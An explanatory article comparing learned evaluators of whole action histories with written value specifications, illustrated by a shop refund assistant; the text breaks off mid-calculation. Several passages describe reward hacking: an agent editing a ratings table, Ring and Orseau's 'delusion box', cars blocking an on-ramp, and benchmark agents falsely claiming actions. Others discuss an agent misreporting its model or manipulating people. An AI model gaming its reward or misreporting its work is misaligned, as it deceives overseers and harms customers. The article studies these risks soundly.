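# Learning how people judge whole histories instead of writing their values down

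## What a learned evaluator of histories is

A learned evaluator of histories is a computer model that predicts how people would judge a complete course of events. Its input is a step-by-step record of what an artificial agent did and what it received in response. Its output is a number, high if people would approve of that course of events and low if they would not. To build one, designers ask people to judge some records, fit the model to their answers, and use it to score records that nobody has looked at. An AI system can then use the scores to choose its behaviour. The main alternative is an explicit specification, which is a statement of values that people write themselves as rules, principles, weights or a formula.

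The proposal dates from 2012, when Bill Hibbard's *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* suggested having learned models of people rate large numbers of histories. In 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained an evaluator on people's comparisons of short video clips of simulated robots and Atari games (*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*). *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) recounts how developers applied the method to language models from 2019 on and used it to train ChatGPT and Claude.

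### Terms and notation

An agent is anything that acts on its surroundings and gets something back from them. Time runs in steps. At step t the agent sends out an action a_t, and its environment returns an observation o_t. The history up to that point is the whole exchange in order:

h = (a1, o1, ..., at, ot)

Machine-learning papers call a history a trajectory and a short stretch of one a segment. A policy is the rule an agent uses to pick its next action, given the history so far.

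A judge is a person who says how good a history is, or which of two histories is better. A judgement is one such answer. The value function u gives every history h a number u(h) between 0 and 1. The evaluator is a learned estimate of u. When developers use it to train an agent, they usually call it a reward model.

The evaluator assigns value to the history h, although people mostly talk about outcomes. Hibbard (2014) argues in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that the actions and observations are the only information the agent has about any outcome, so the most general definition of an outcome is the history itself. The agent can never distinguish two outcomes that leave identical traces in h.

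Putting a single number on each history is a stronger commitment than it looks. Hibbard rests it on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944, about preferences between lotteries (gambles that yield various outcomes with known probabilities). Numbers whose averages reproduce the preferences exist exactly when four conditions hold:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the person prefers one or rates them equal.
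- Transitivity: if L is at least as good as K, and M at least as good as L, then M is at least as good as K.
- Continuity: if L lies between K and M, some mixture of K and M is exactly as good as L.
- Independence: mixing the same third lottery into both sides leaves a preference as it was.

Real people fail these tests, most obviously completeness. A judge sometimes cannot say which of two histories is better, yet does not think them equal. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (2024) discusses an objection it credits to Eckersley, that objective functions are a poor fit for human values, and works with partial orders, in which two options can stay unranked. An evaluator that returns numbers must either rank such a pair or declare a tie.

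### The refund assistant

Suppose a shop uses an AI assistant to settle customer complaints. The assistant has four actions: look up the account, ask the customer, pay a refund, and close the case. A customer writes in about a lamp, and the case could go either of these ways.

| Step | Ask-first history | Pay-first history |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up the account: one lamp, 40 euros, delivered | Look up the account: one lamp, 40 euros, delivered |
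| 2 | Ask the customer: the lamp arrived broken | Pay a refund: 40 euros sent |
| 3 | Pay a refund: 40 euros sent | Ask the customer: the lamp arrived broken |
| 4 | Close the case: closed | Close the case: closed |

Both histories contain the same four actions and the same four observations, and both end with the customer 40 euros better off and the case closed. Most managers would still see a difference. In the pay-first history, the assistant sent the money before it knew whether the shop owed it, and the answer at step 3 happened to justify the payment. If the customer had written that the lamp was fine but the colour was wrong, the assistant would already have sent the money.

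A judge might give 0.9 to asking first and 0.4 to paying first. Another might not mind paying first, because 40 euros is a small amount and customers hate questions. The evaluator's job is to predict such answers, whether or not they favor asking first.

### End states and step-by-step rewards

A scoring rule that checks only how the case ended gives both histories the same score. Some tests of AI agents work roughly like this. In τ-bench, a widely used benchmark, an agent handles retail orders or airline bookings for a simulated customer. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) describes the agent's reward as derived from the state of the database.

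Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, re-examined the runs that τ-bench counts as successes. They tested three models on the retail and airline tasks, with four attempts per task, and looked for violations along the way, such as skipping a required check, misstating the shop's policy, or claiming to have done something the agent had not done. Between 27% and 78% of the successes contained at least one violation. After they excluded those runs, no model completed more than 24% of tasks properly on all four attempts.

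The exact shares may be inaccurate, because GPT-5 did the grading and was also one of the three agents tested. When the researchers analysed 131 cases by hand, they also found faults in the benchmark, including task definitions that leave out legitimate solutions. All three models now have successors, but a better agent does not fix the weakness in the scoring.

One reply is to enlarge the end state so that the database logs when the assistant asked and when it paid, and the score depends on that log. This works because the log is the history, stored as part of the end state.

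Another reply is to score each step as it happens and add up the scores. This is standard in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error and receives a numerical reward at every step. A Markov reward depends only on the current situation, the action and the situation that follows. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks such a reward can express. One of their definitions of a task is an ordering over trajectories, which covers how the agent reaches a goal as well as whether it does. They proved that some of these orderings cannot be expressed by any Markov reward.

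In the refund case, for example, suppose the reward depends only on the action (r_ask for asking and r_pay for paying), and a discount γ between 0 and 1 multiplies the reward at the later step.

- Asking then paying totals r_ask + γ·r_pay.
- Paying then asking totals r_pay + γ·r_ask.
- Asking twice and never paying totals r_ask + γ·r_ask.

Asking first scores higher than paying first only if r_ask is larger than r_pay. But the customer with the broken lamp should get the money, so asking and then paying must also score higher than asking twice, which requires r_pay to be larger than r_ask. No two numbers satisfy both conditions. Both can be met if the reward may also depend on whether the assistant has already asked, which again means copying part of the history into the current state.

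### Dewey's argument about reward

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, objected to reward on other grounds. A reinforcement learning agent has one goal, to maximise expected reward, and no human has that goal. Dewey argued that the actions of very capable agents of this type will therefore often conflict with human goals.

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) writes the reward-maximising agent as a special case of the general one. Each observation has two parts, o_t = (ô_t, r_t), where r_t is the reward and ô_t is everything else the agent observes. The value of a history is the latest reward, u(h) = r_t. This formula omits the actions and every ô_t, so the agent is indifferent between two histories with the same rewards, however differently a person would judge them.

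Suppose the shop's assistant gets a reward of 1 whenever the customer leaves five stars. The ask-first and pay-first histories both earn 1. So does a history in which the assistant pays 40 euros to someone whose lamp is fine, so a policy of paying every customer immediately would score very well. If the assistant had a fifth action that let it edit the ratings table, a history in which it edited the table and never spoke to a customer would also earn 1.

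Ring and Orseau, whose work Hibbard summarises, describe an extreme case of this, a "delusion box" through which the agent can rewrite its own observations. The reward inside the box is always 1, which is higher than the average reward outside it. As the agent becomes more certain that the box exists, the expected value of using it approaches 1, and past some level of certainty using it is the better choice. Hibbard notes that their arguments have the form of proofs but are not complete.

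Dewey had "ultraintelligent" agents in mind, and an assistant that settles lamp complaints is not one. The agent's indifference still applies at that scale, because it follows from the definition of the agent and doesn't depend on intelligence. But finding the histories where the reward differs from what the designers intended does take ability, and a weak agent with four actions may never find one.

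Dewey's remedy was an agent he called a value learner. Its utility function is unknown at the start, and the designers specify what counts as evidence about it. People's judgements of histories could be one source of that evidence.

According to *Utility versus Reward function*, a forum post on the mathematics, rewards and values of histories are equivalent over a finite number of steps if the reward may depend on the history. With infinitely many steps the equivalence fails in one direction, because some bounded utility functions have no corresponding reward function. Dewey's complaint therefore applies specifically to a reward that the agent receives as one more observation and that stands in for what the designers wanted. A version of it also applies to learned evaluators, because an agent that maximises an evaluator's score is indifferent to everything the score leaves out.

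### What whole histories cost

Abel and colleagues kept to Markov rewards partly because they doubted that rewards over whole histories are reasonable to learn. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with length. If any of ten observations can follow each of the assistant's four actions, there are 40 possible steps, about 2.6 million histories of four steps, and more than ten thousand trillion of ten steps. Judges will see only a tiny fraction of these, so the evaluator has to extrapolate to the rest from whatever they have in common with the judged ones.

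In practice, designers have built simpler evaluators than the definition above describes. Akrour and colleagues asked people about whole trajectories in 2012 and 2014, but on much smaller problems. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues showed people clips of only one or two seconds. Their evaluator also scored each step separately and added up the scores, so it could take account of the order of events only as far as the latest observations revealed it. The reward models behind chat assistants are closer to the definition because they rate a piece of text as a whole.

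### Statements, judgements and behaviour

People's statements about what they value, their judgements of particular histories, and their behaviour are three kinds of evidence about their values. A learned evaluator of histories draws on the judgements. In the shop, a manager might state the rule "never pay before establishing the fault", then read the two lamp histories and judge the ask-first one better. The shop's records might show the same manager refunding small sums on a busy Saturday without asking any questions.

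The three can conflict, and behaviour is perhaps the hardest to read. The manager may believe that small refunds should be quick, or the queue may have been long, or head office may count closed cases, and the records would look the same. Inverse reinforcement learning, the main technique for inferring values from behaviour, searches for the reward function that the observed behaviour would maximise, so its classical form assumes the behaviour is optimal. It also needs somebody who can do the task. Christiano and colleagues turned to comparisons partly because no person can demonstrate how to move a robot with many joints and a very non-human body, though people can recognise good movement.

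*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl et al., 2025) defines six kinds of feedback, most of which fit under these headings. Ratings from 1 to 10 and comparisons of two segments are judgements. Demonstrations are behaviour. Descriptions, which attach a value to a set of features rather than to a single trajectory, are close to statements, and so are preferences between two sets of features. Corrections combine behaviour and judgement, because the person replaces a flawed segment with one they consider better.

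The headings distinguish evidence by where it came from, and the mathematics can blur them further because the form of the training data does not always show the source. For example, to learn from demonstrations, Metz and colleagues pair each one with random behaviour and train the model as if somebody had compared the two and preferred the demonstration.

The choice between statements and judgements matters only if the two differ enough. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared them in the same people, using a public dataset from late 2023. In it, 1,396 participants first said how much seven qualities of an AI response, such as factuality, safety and creativity, mattered to them. They then rated 29,347 responses from 21 language models on a scale from 1 to 100. Participants who said a quality mattered a lot tended to prefer responses from models that other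 participants saw as strong on it, but they did not prefer responses that scored higher on measures of that quality computed from the text. Length, formatting and the language of refusal, which the survey had not asked about, correlated with the ratings at least as strongly as those computed measures did.

A single reply is a very short history, so the study doesn't show how people would judge a long one. Its results make it hard to treat a list of priorities as a substitute for ratings, but they don't show that the ratings are right. A participant who gives a long answer 90 out of 100 may want long answers, or may have mistaken length for thoroughness and would lower the score if someone pointed this out.

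## Asking people for rules or asking them to judge cases

Designers who want an AI system to act on people's values can ask people for rules, such as the shop manager's "never pay before establishing the fault", or show them cases and ask how good each one is. They can't ask about every history, because there are too many.

### Counting the histories

Suppose the refund assistant takes ten steps, with four actions to choose from at each, and that the replies it receives depend only on what it has done. Its choices then fix the whole history, and the number of possible histories is

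4^10 = 1,048,576

A manager who judged one a minute, day and night, would need 728 days, or about two years.

A rule such as "never pay before asking" covers all the histories at once. In 523,776 of them the assistant asks before making any payment, in another 523,776 it pays before asking anything, and in the remaining 1,024 it does neither. The first two counts are equal because swapping every "ask" with "pay" turns one group into the other. The rule therefore permits 524,800 histories and forbids the rest, although whoever wrote it probably had three or four in mind. It permits a history in which the assistant asks once and then pays 40 euros nine times. It might also forbid one in which paying at once was right because the account already held the courier's report of a smashed lamp.

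A manager who judges 200 histories instead has seen about 0.02% of them. If a few of the 200 contain double payments, the evaluator may learn that the manager dislikes double payments, even though nobody mentioned them. If none do, the evaluator has no evidence of how the manager views them.

Both approaches require generalising from a few cases. A person writing rules does this before the system runs, while a model learning from people's judgements does it afterwards. The disagreement is over whether the person or the model generalises better.

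### The comparison with machine translation

Hibbard argues against rules by pointing to machine translation. Programs that applied rules written by expert linguists were not very accurate, because language has too many special cases. Programs that learned statistically from large samples of real usage did better. Hibbard thinks human values are also too complex for people to reduce to rules, so statistical learning may capture them better than asking people to describe them. He considers translating language and learning values to be related tasks because people express their values in language.

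The *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012) contains an earlier version of the argument. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, an AI safety non-profit, described a "Golem Genie" that enforces whatever goal it receives, exactly and forever. If someone tells it to maximise pleasure, it fills the universe with tiny minds repeating one pleasant experience. Hibbard replied that maximum pleasure is a poor summary of what people value, and that any other summary a person could write would be inaccurate too.

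Muehlhauser agreed with that, but he didn't think it made learning the easy option. "Learn human values and maximise their satisfaction" is itself an instruction that somebody has to make precise. They have to decide who counts as human, whether a person's values are whatever the brain currently encodes or what the person would want after reflection, and how the system should combine people who disagree. The shop's owner faces similar questions on a smaller scale, such as whether customers are among the judges, whether a verdict from the end of a twelve-hour shift counts, and what to do when two managers give opposite answers. So a method based on judgements still needs some written rules about judging, though far fewer of them.

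Hibbard also concedes that the problem is circular, because learning human values accurately requires powerful AI, which is the kind of AI that most needs to have learned them already. His proposed solution relies on learned models of people that rate possible futures.

The analogy seems weakest on what counts as success. Bilingual readers will usually agree that a translation is bad, but two managers may disagree about a refund. A shop also might not want an assistant that reproduces how its managers actually decide, whereas a language program succeeds if it reproduces how people actually use language.

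### Choice blindness

The best-known evidence that people can't report their own values comes from *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005). In the experiment, 120 participants each saw 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had not chosen, then asked the participant to explain the choice.

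Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps at the time, or 13%. Adding the swaps they mentioned later brought the total to no more than 26%. They noticed somewhat more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose, but whether the faces looked alike made no difference. Most participants explained a choice they had not made. Some cited features that only the swapped-in face had, such as dark hair when they had picked the blonde woman. Independent raters found explanations of swapped choices just as detailed, emotional and confident as explanations of real ones. A few participants described the face they had originally chosen, for example praising a woman's smile while holding a photograph of a different woman who looked solemn.

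The researchers named the effect choice blindness. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, cite it as evidence that people don't know their own desires and therefore can't specify them for a machine. (They describe the participants as male, and Hibbard repeats this, but 70 of the 120 were women.)

The experiment shows only that people will sincerely give reasons that played no part in their choice. That is a good reason to distrust a rule that someone produces on the spot to explain a verdict. But the experiment doesn't test a rule that someone has thought about for a week, and few people have rules about attractiveness at all. Later experiments applied the method to weightier subjects. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* used it on investments and pensions. When researchers reversed people's answers about moral and political questions, the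 participants noticed between a third and a half of the reversals, according to Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*. That is still a poor rate, but much better than 13%.

The experiment also counts against relying on judgements. A participant who accepts the other photograph without noticing probably had no strong preference between the faces, yet an evaluator would have learned from that choice as if it showed one. Muehlhauser and Helm themselves reject learning from cases. They retell a story about an army project that trained a neural network on photographs of a forest with and without tanks. The photographs with tanks were taken on a sunny day and the others on a cloudy one, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. They conclude that goal systems must be explicit to be safe. Since they also think people's current values are too complex to write down, they suggest working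 out what people would want if they knew more and had thought it over.

Wu tested choice blindness on the kind of judgement used to train chat assistants. Fifty people recruited online compared pairs of AI responses and picked the better one. Four times for each person, Wu used the next page to show them the response they had rejected, labelled as the one they had picked, and asked them to justify the choice. They objected to 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people never objected.

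In ordinary data collection, nobody swaps the responses after the click, so the record holds the answer that the person gave, and the 91% figure doesn't mean that 91% of such judgements are wrong. It is more troubling for anyone who wants to learn from judgements that Wu's participants agreed with the existing labels on the same pairs only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The researchers who built the dataset had agreed with their own annotators 63% of the time. Some of this disagreement may reflect real differences between people, which would make the data harder to summarise in one evaluator but wouldn't make anybody's judgement unreliable.

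Unstable answers harm training most in close cases. Wu trained reward models on labels with deliberate errors. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest difference in score nearly destroyed what the models learned, while reversing them on the 30% with the largest difference did little harm. One remedy Wu proposes is to have people state their criteria before they choose, which would use rules to help them judge cases.

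### Stated weights and fitted weights

Choice blindness concerns single choices. Psychologists have also studied whether experts' decisions match their own descriptions of how much each consideration matters, which is closer to the designer's question.

The usual method has the expert decide a few dozen or a few hundred cases described by the same features. The researcher then fits a formula such as

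decision = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + ... + wn·xn

where each x is a feature of the case and each w is the weight that best reproduces the decisions. Separately, the expert divides 100 points among the features. A shop manager might give 40 points to the customer's record, 30 to the price, 20 to the fault and 10 to the customer's politeness, while the weights fitted to 200 refund decisions come out at 5, 80, 15 and 0.

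Slovic and Lichtenstein reviewed this research in 1971, in *Comparison of Bayesian and Regression Approaches to the Study of Information Processing in Judgment*. They found that people, like the made-up manager, tend to overstate the importance of minor considerations and understate how heavily they rely on one or two. A system built from the manager's stated points would therefore give politeness more weight than the manager does.

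The fitted weights may not be the manager's true values, because they depend on the cases in the sample. If every refund is between 38 and 42 euros, price will look unimportant however much the manager cares about it. If rude customers also tend to have cheap lamps, the formula can't separate the effect of rudeness from the effect of price. The manager might also be embarrassed by the fitted weight of 80 for price. In that case the stated weights describe how the manager wants to decide, and a designer could reasonably prefer them.

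People may know more about their own policies than they can put into numbers. In *A Note on the Assessment of Self-Insight in Judgment Research* (1989), Reilly and Doherty gave judges sets of fitted weights that included their own, and a substantial number could pick theirs out. That suggests a practical compromise of fitting the weights to people's judgements, then showing them the result and letting them object.

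### Rules that a language model reads

People who favour rules argue that others can read a rule, debate it and change it, though they don't usually claim that rules capture everything. If the assistant refuses a refund for a lamp that the manufacturer has recalled, the manager can find the rule responsible and add an exception that afternoon. With a learned evaluator, the manager would have to collect judgements about recalls, retrain the model, and check that its scores for other cases had not shifted. A customer who loses a dispute can also ask which rule applied, whereas a score of 0.31 from a model would be a poor explanation of the decision.

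The old objection to rules was that machines take them literally. Muehlhauser and Helm list literalness and power as the two properties that make their genie dangerous. Hibbard illustrates the problem with a chief executive who tells an AI to maximise profits without harming anyone. The AI would have to determine whether hard bargaining, lobbying, or generosity that bankrupts the shareholders counts as harm. Hibbard takes this as a reason to put numbers on outcomes instead of writing rules.

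A current language model can answer many such questions sensibly. Given the rule "never pay before establishing the fault" and an account that contains the courier's damage report, it will most likely treat the fault as established and pay, even though nobody wrote an exception for couriers.

This changes the translation analogy. Hibbard's linguists failed with programs that applied their rules mechanically. The program that now reads the shop's rule learned language statistically from an enormous amount of text, as he recommended, and it uses what it learned to interpret words like "establishing". Statistical learning worked better than written rules for translation, and it has since made written rules usable again. But the text of the rule no longer settles what the system will do, because that also depends on how the model interprets the text, which nobody has written down.

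AI companies have taken up this option. Anthropic published a long constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. The constitution says rules are more transparent, more predictable and harder to manipulate, but also fail to anticipate situations and can lead to bad results when someone follows them rigidly. So it mostly explains reasons and asks for judgement, with a short list of absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to make biological weapons. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, first published in 2024 and revised several times since, relies more on structure. It ranks instructions by who gave them, and separates rules that nobody can override from defaults that a developer or user may change. It also includes judged cases, in the form of sample exchanges with a good and a bad reply, so it doesn't rely on rules alone either.

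Rubrics apply the same idea to training. A rubric is a checklist for one particular task, and a language model checks a response against it. Gunjal and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned such checklists into a training reward. If item j has weight w_j, and c_j is 1 when the response meets it and 0 when it does not, one version of the reward is

r = (w1·c1 + ... + wk·ck) / (w1 + ... + wk)

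For the broken lamp, the items might be "found out what was wrong before paying" (weight 3), "stated the refund policy correctly" (2) and "apologised" (1). If the assistant states the policy correctly and apologises in both histories, the one where it asks first scores 1 and the one where it pays first scores 0.5. On medical and scientific questions, training with rubrics worked better than training on a single overall grade that a model gave each response without a rubric. The strongest version gave the grading model the whole checklist and had it produce one overall score, rather than adding up the weights.

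A rubric is easier to write than a general rule because it only has to fit one case. For the same reason it doesn't generalise. Someone, or more often another language model, has to write a new one for every task.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) examined how much specifications leave open. They generated scenarios that force a choice between two legitimate principles and gave them to twelve leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The models' responses diverged significantly in more than 70,000 scenarios. Large divergence was a good predictor of problems in the specification itself, such as principles that contradict each other or wording that supports two readings.

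The researchers searched for conflicts, so the figure of 70,000 is weak evidence of how often users run into one. The models also came from different companies with different specifications and training, so some of their disagreement has nothing to do with unclear rules. Still, the method gives rule writers a new way to find cases where their text gives no clear answer. They can then ask people to judge those cases and revise the text.

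A model that reads rules may also give way when someone argues with it. Besides the human participants, Wu tested fifteen language models as judges of AI responses. Nine of them almost always objected when the experimenter calmly attributed to them a choice they hadn't made. But when the experimenter openly pressured the models to abandon a choice they had made, the median model gave way 91% of the time. None of the fifteen is among today's strongest models. The refund assistant would face this kind of pressure from customers who want their money, while a grader that applies a rubric in the background would not.

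### Direct comparisons

The most direct test of the two methods is *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019). It studied 412 Food Rescue, a charity that collects surplus food and decides which organisation gets each donation. Donors, recipients, volunteers and staff each built two models of how the charity should decide.

For one model, participants compared 40 to 50 randomly generated pairs of recipient organisations, described by eight factors such as travel time, poverty rate and weeks since the last donation. Many answered another 50 to 100 pairs later. The researchers assumed that person i gives option x a value of

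μ_i(x) = β_i · x

plus random noise, where x lists the factors and β_i holds that person's weights. They then found the weights that best explained the person's choices. For the other model, participants wrote a scoring scheme themselves. They assigned points to the levels of each factor, tried the scheme on three to five pairs, and adjusted it.

Participants then judged 50 new pairs. Afterwards they looked at graphs of both models, labelled only X and Y, and reviewed the cases where a model had disagreed with them or with the other model. Finally, they chose the model that better represented their beliefs. Ten of the 15 chose the learned model and five chose their own rules.

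The researchers published accuracy figures for 14 people. On average, the learned models correctly predicted 83% of the new judgements and the written rules 78%. The learned model was more accurate for ten people, the rules were more accurate for three, and the two tied for one. The gap was large for some people. For one volunteer, the learned model got 56% right, barely better than guessing, and the rules got 80%.

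The test favoured the learned models in two ways. It measured how well each model predicted pairwise choices, which the learned models had been trained to do. And 13 participants had given their extra answers after writing their rules, so the learned models could reflect what they had worked out while writing them. One volunteer noticed while writing her rules that she had sometimes favoured small organisations and sometimes large ones. She decided that size shouldn't matter, then checked whether she could stick to that in her new comparisons. Lee and colleagues say that the sample is too small for general claims about accuracy, and that for many people the learned model was the more recent one.

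One recipient kept his own rules even though they predicted 76% of his choices and the learned model predicted 90%. He thought that policy should follow from principles, and he didn't trust his own case-by-case answers. If he is right, the 24% of choices that departed from his rules were mistakes, and the model had learned to repeat them. We can't tell from the accuracy figures whether he is right.

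Other participants chose their rules because their learned models had picked up patterns they disagreed with, such as giving steadily more weight to larger organisations. They could discover this only because the model was a simple weighted sum that the researchers could draw as a graph. The evaluators behind chat assistants have billions of parameters, too many for anyone to inspect this way.

Market researchers have compared the methods for much longer, and one of their results goes the other way. In conjoint analysis, people rate complete product descriptions and the analyst infers how much each attribute matters. Asking people directly is cheaper. *Surprising Robustness of the Self-Explicated Approach to Customer Preference Structure Measurement* (Srinivasan and Park, 1997) tested how well direct questions predicted MBA students' job choices, both alone and combined with a conjoint exercise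 on the attributes that mattered most to each student. Direct questions alone predicted slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Perhaps MBA students know what they want from a job. They have been comparing salaries and cities for months, and the form lists attributes they already use to compare jobs. Few people have a settled view on how to weigh a neighbourhood's poverty rate against a volunteer's driving time. If that explanation is right, stated weights work where people have had practice and the list of attributes is complete.

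*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to interview people about the articles they like to read, a moral question, and what makes an email address valid. The model asked open questions in some versions and proposed borderline cases in others. Other participants labelled examples or wrote their own instructions. The researchers then tested how well a language model could predict each person's answers to new cases from what that person had supplied. The interviews were often more informative than the labels or the written instructions. Participants also found the interviews less effort, and said the questions raised considerations they hadn't thought of. An interview that proposes a borderline case and asks for the reason collects a judgement and a rule at once, which may be why it does well.

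These comparisons all concern single choices, so they leave out much of what makes a history hard to judge. *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation*, a 2025 study by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI agents, came closer to judging whole histories. METR gave an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real programming tasks from open-source projects. The agent's attempts passed automated tests, about as explicit as a specification can get, 38% of the time. When people reviewed the work as they would a colleague's, they found none of it ready to merge into the project. Code that passed the tests often lacked documentation or tests of its own, or was hard to maintain.

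Today's agents are far better programmers than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and both percentages would surely be higher now, but the gap between them matters more here. The projects' maintainers cared about all those things and could have listed many of them if asked. Reviewers noticed them even though nobody had turned them into tests, and some, such as whether the next programmer will understand the code, are hard to write a test for. The sample is small, and a grader with a good rubric might have caught some of the same faults.

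### Repairing a hand-written reward

Designers can combine both methods by writing a rough rule, seeing what goes wrong, and using people's judgements to fix the rule. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) automated this process in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*.

Their method starts with a reward that a person has written, r_written, and adds a learned correction g:

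r_repaired(s, a, s′) = r_written(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′)

Here s is the situation before an action, a is the action, and s′ is the situation after it. At the start g is zero everywhere. The system trains a policy on the current reward, and a judge compares whole histories from that policy with histories from a reference policy, such as one that imitates what people already do. The system then adjusts g to fit the judge's answers, trains a new policy, and repeats the comparison.

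Suppose the shop's written reward gives 1 point for each closed case and subtracts 0.1 for each question, because customers hate questions. The trained policy closes every complaint immediately and scores 1. The reference policy asks once, pays and closes, and scores 0.9. The manager prefers the reference history, so the written reward ranks the pair wrongly. The system could fix this by adding more than 0.1 to the good history's score or subtracting more than 0.1 from the bad one's.

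The method favours taking points off. It chooses g to make this total as small as possible:

misfit to the judgements + λ1 · (size of g on pairs the written reward ranked correctly) + λ2 · (size of g on the preferred history in pairs it ranked wrongly)

The λ1 term leaves the written reward unchanged where it already works. The λ2 term discourages bonuses for the preferred history, so the correction instead lowers the reward for the bad one, here through a penalty for closing a case with the complaint unanswered. This assumes that hand-written rewards usually go wrong by rewarding something too much, which the agent then exploits. Both λ values shrink over time, so enough judgements can override this assumption when it is false.

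Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried the method in four simulations with faulty rewards. In one, self-driving cars rewarded for average speed had learned to block a motorway on-ramp so that nobody could merge and slow the traffic. In another, the reward for managing a diabetic patient gave more weight to the cost of treatment than to the patient's health. Repairing the reward matched or beat every alternative in all four simulations, including learning a reward from judgements alone. It also needed fewer judgements in every simulation except the motorway, where it did no better than learning from judgements alone. The resulting policies also outperformed the reference policies.

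No people took part, however. The program generated the judgements from the true reward plus noise, so the simulated judges had consistent values and their errors followed the pattern that the method assumes. They could also compare diabetes histories of 5,760 steps each, which no person could do in a minute. The correction has the limits of any Markov reward, because g scores each step separately. In the diabetes simulation, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse.

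For the shop, a sensible choice between rules and judgements would depend on what the manager can say in advance. A spending limit belongs in a rule, because the manager knows the number, a breach is easy to detect, and an auditor may ask about it. A rule is also better where the manager doesn't trust the staff's case-by-case verdicts, as the recipient at the food charity didn't trust his own. The manager will recognise in a transcript whether an assistant handled an upset customer well, but will struggle to define it, so it makes sense to collect judgements, provided that several managers judging the same transcripts mostly agree. If they don't, a learned evaluator will average over their disagreement, and the managers would do better to argue it out and settle it with a rule.

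## Hibbard's design: learned models of people rate possible futures

A good enough model of a manager could judge a million histories, even if the manager could judge only 200. Hibbard built his 2012 proposal around this idea. An AI system first learns a model of the world with everyone in it, then uses its models of those people to rate the futures it could bring about. A person model is a learned model of one individual that can answer questions in that person's place. A person model that gave 1,000 answers a second could rate all 1,048,576 of the refund assistant's ten-step histories in under 18 minutes, compared with two years for the manager.

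Hibbard's design is for an AI far more capable than people that acts on behalf of everyone on Earth, so it includes precautions that no shop would take.

### The observing agent

Safe AI needs human values, but learning those values needs powerful AI. Hibbard avoids this circularity by dividing the work between two agents. An observing agent learns the model and never acts. An acting agent starts only when the model is finished, and uses it to decide what to do.

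The observing agent looks for the computer program that best explains the history h it has recorded. It picks the program q with the highest score, where

score(q) = P(h | q) · 4^(−|q|)

P(h | q) is the probability that q would produce the observations in h in response to the actions in h, and |q| is the length of q in bits. A program scores well if it fits h, but each extra bit of length divides its score by four.

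Suppose the agent has watched three customers and recorded 1 for a satisfied customer and 0 for an unsatisfied one, giving 1, 0, 1. A 10-bit program that produces a 1 with probability 0.8 each time would produce this record with probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. A 12-bit program that repeats the pattern 1, 0, 1 would produce it with certainty, but its two extra bits divide its score by 16, so the shorter program scores about twice as high. If the next three customers also go 1, 0, 1, the shorter program's probability of producing the full record falls to about 0.016, and the longer program scores nearly four times as high.

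The program Hibbard wants would have to explain far more than this, including what people say and how they respond to each other. It would also have to predict the results of an agent's actions, so the record must contain actions, which the observing agent can't supply. Hibbard assigns these to many separate "surrogate" agents of roughly human ability. Each surrogate talks with one person while the observing agent watches. The surrogates never communicate with each other, so Hibbard thinks none of them could build a model of society, which is the knowledge he considers dangerous.

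Hibbard calls the design "very intrusive" because it records people's dealings with each other as well as with their surrogates. He suggests that people might consent to being modelled in exchange for having their values count, so presumably the values of anyone who refused would not count.

### The argument that it won't misreport

Hibbard offers a short proof that the observing agent won't hand over a false model to get its way, as an agent with goals of its own might. He treats the score as the agent's goal and the report as its only action. The score depends only on the recorded history and the program. The history is over when the agent makes its report, so no report can change it, and the agent gains nothing by misreporting. The agent also makes no predictions. Its data may contain enough information to work out what people will do with the report, but it never calculates this.

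Hibbard says the result may seem obvious, and for the agent as he defines it, it is. An agent that never compares reports by their consequences won't choose one for its consequences. The assumptions matter more than the proof:

- The agent finds the best program by exact search. A real system would use something like a trained neural network, and the proof doesn't cover whatever else training might produce.
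- The surrogates are safe. They do all the talking, and the proof doesn't apply to them. A surrogate that knows only one person could still manipulate that person.
- The history is finished before learning starts. But Hibbard also wants the acting agent to relearn the model regularly, perhaps at every step, to keep up with changes in people. By then the agent's own actions are producing part of the history, and it may be able to influence what it later learns.

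Even if the agent accurately reports the program that best fits the record, that program could be wrong about how a person would react to anything the record doesn't contain.

### Asking a person model for a rating

Once the acting agent has the model, it can run it forward to see where a course of action leads, then ask the modelled people what they think. The person model for d gives a number w between 0 and 1. Since the model includes chance, the same question can get different answers on different runs, so Hibbard takes an average:

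u_d = Σ P(z″ | z′) · w(z″) / Σ P(z″ | z′)

Here z′ is one run of the model up to the end of the possible future. In each continuation z″ of that run, the agent asks person d for a rating, and w(z″) is d's answer. The value that d places on the future is the average of d's possible answers, weighted by their probabilities.

Take the pay-first history, in which the assistant refunds 40 euros before asking what is wrong with the lamp. Suppose the manager's model answers 0.4 with probability 0.5, answers 0.6 with probability 0.3, and gives no answer within the time limit with probability 0.2. The value is

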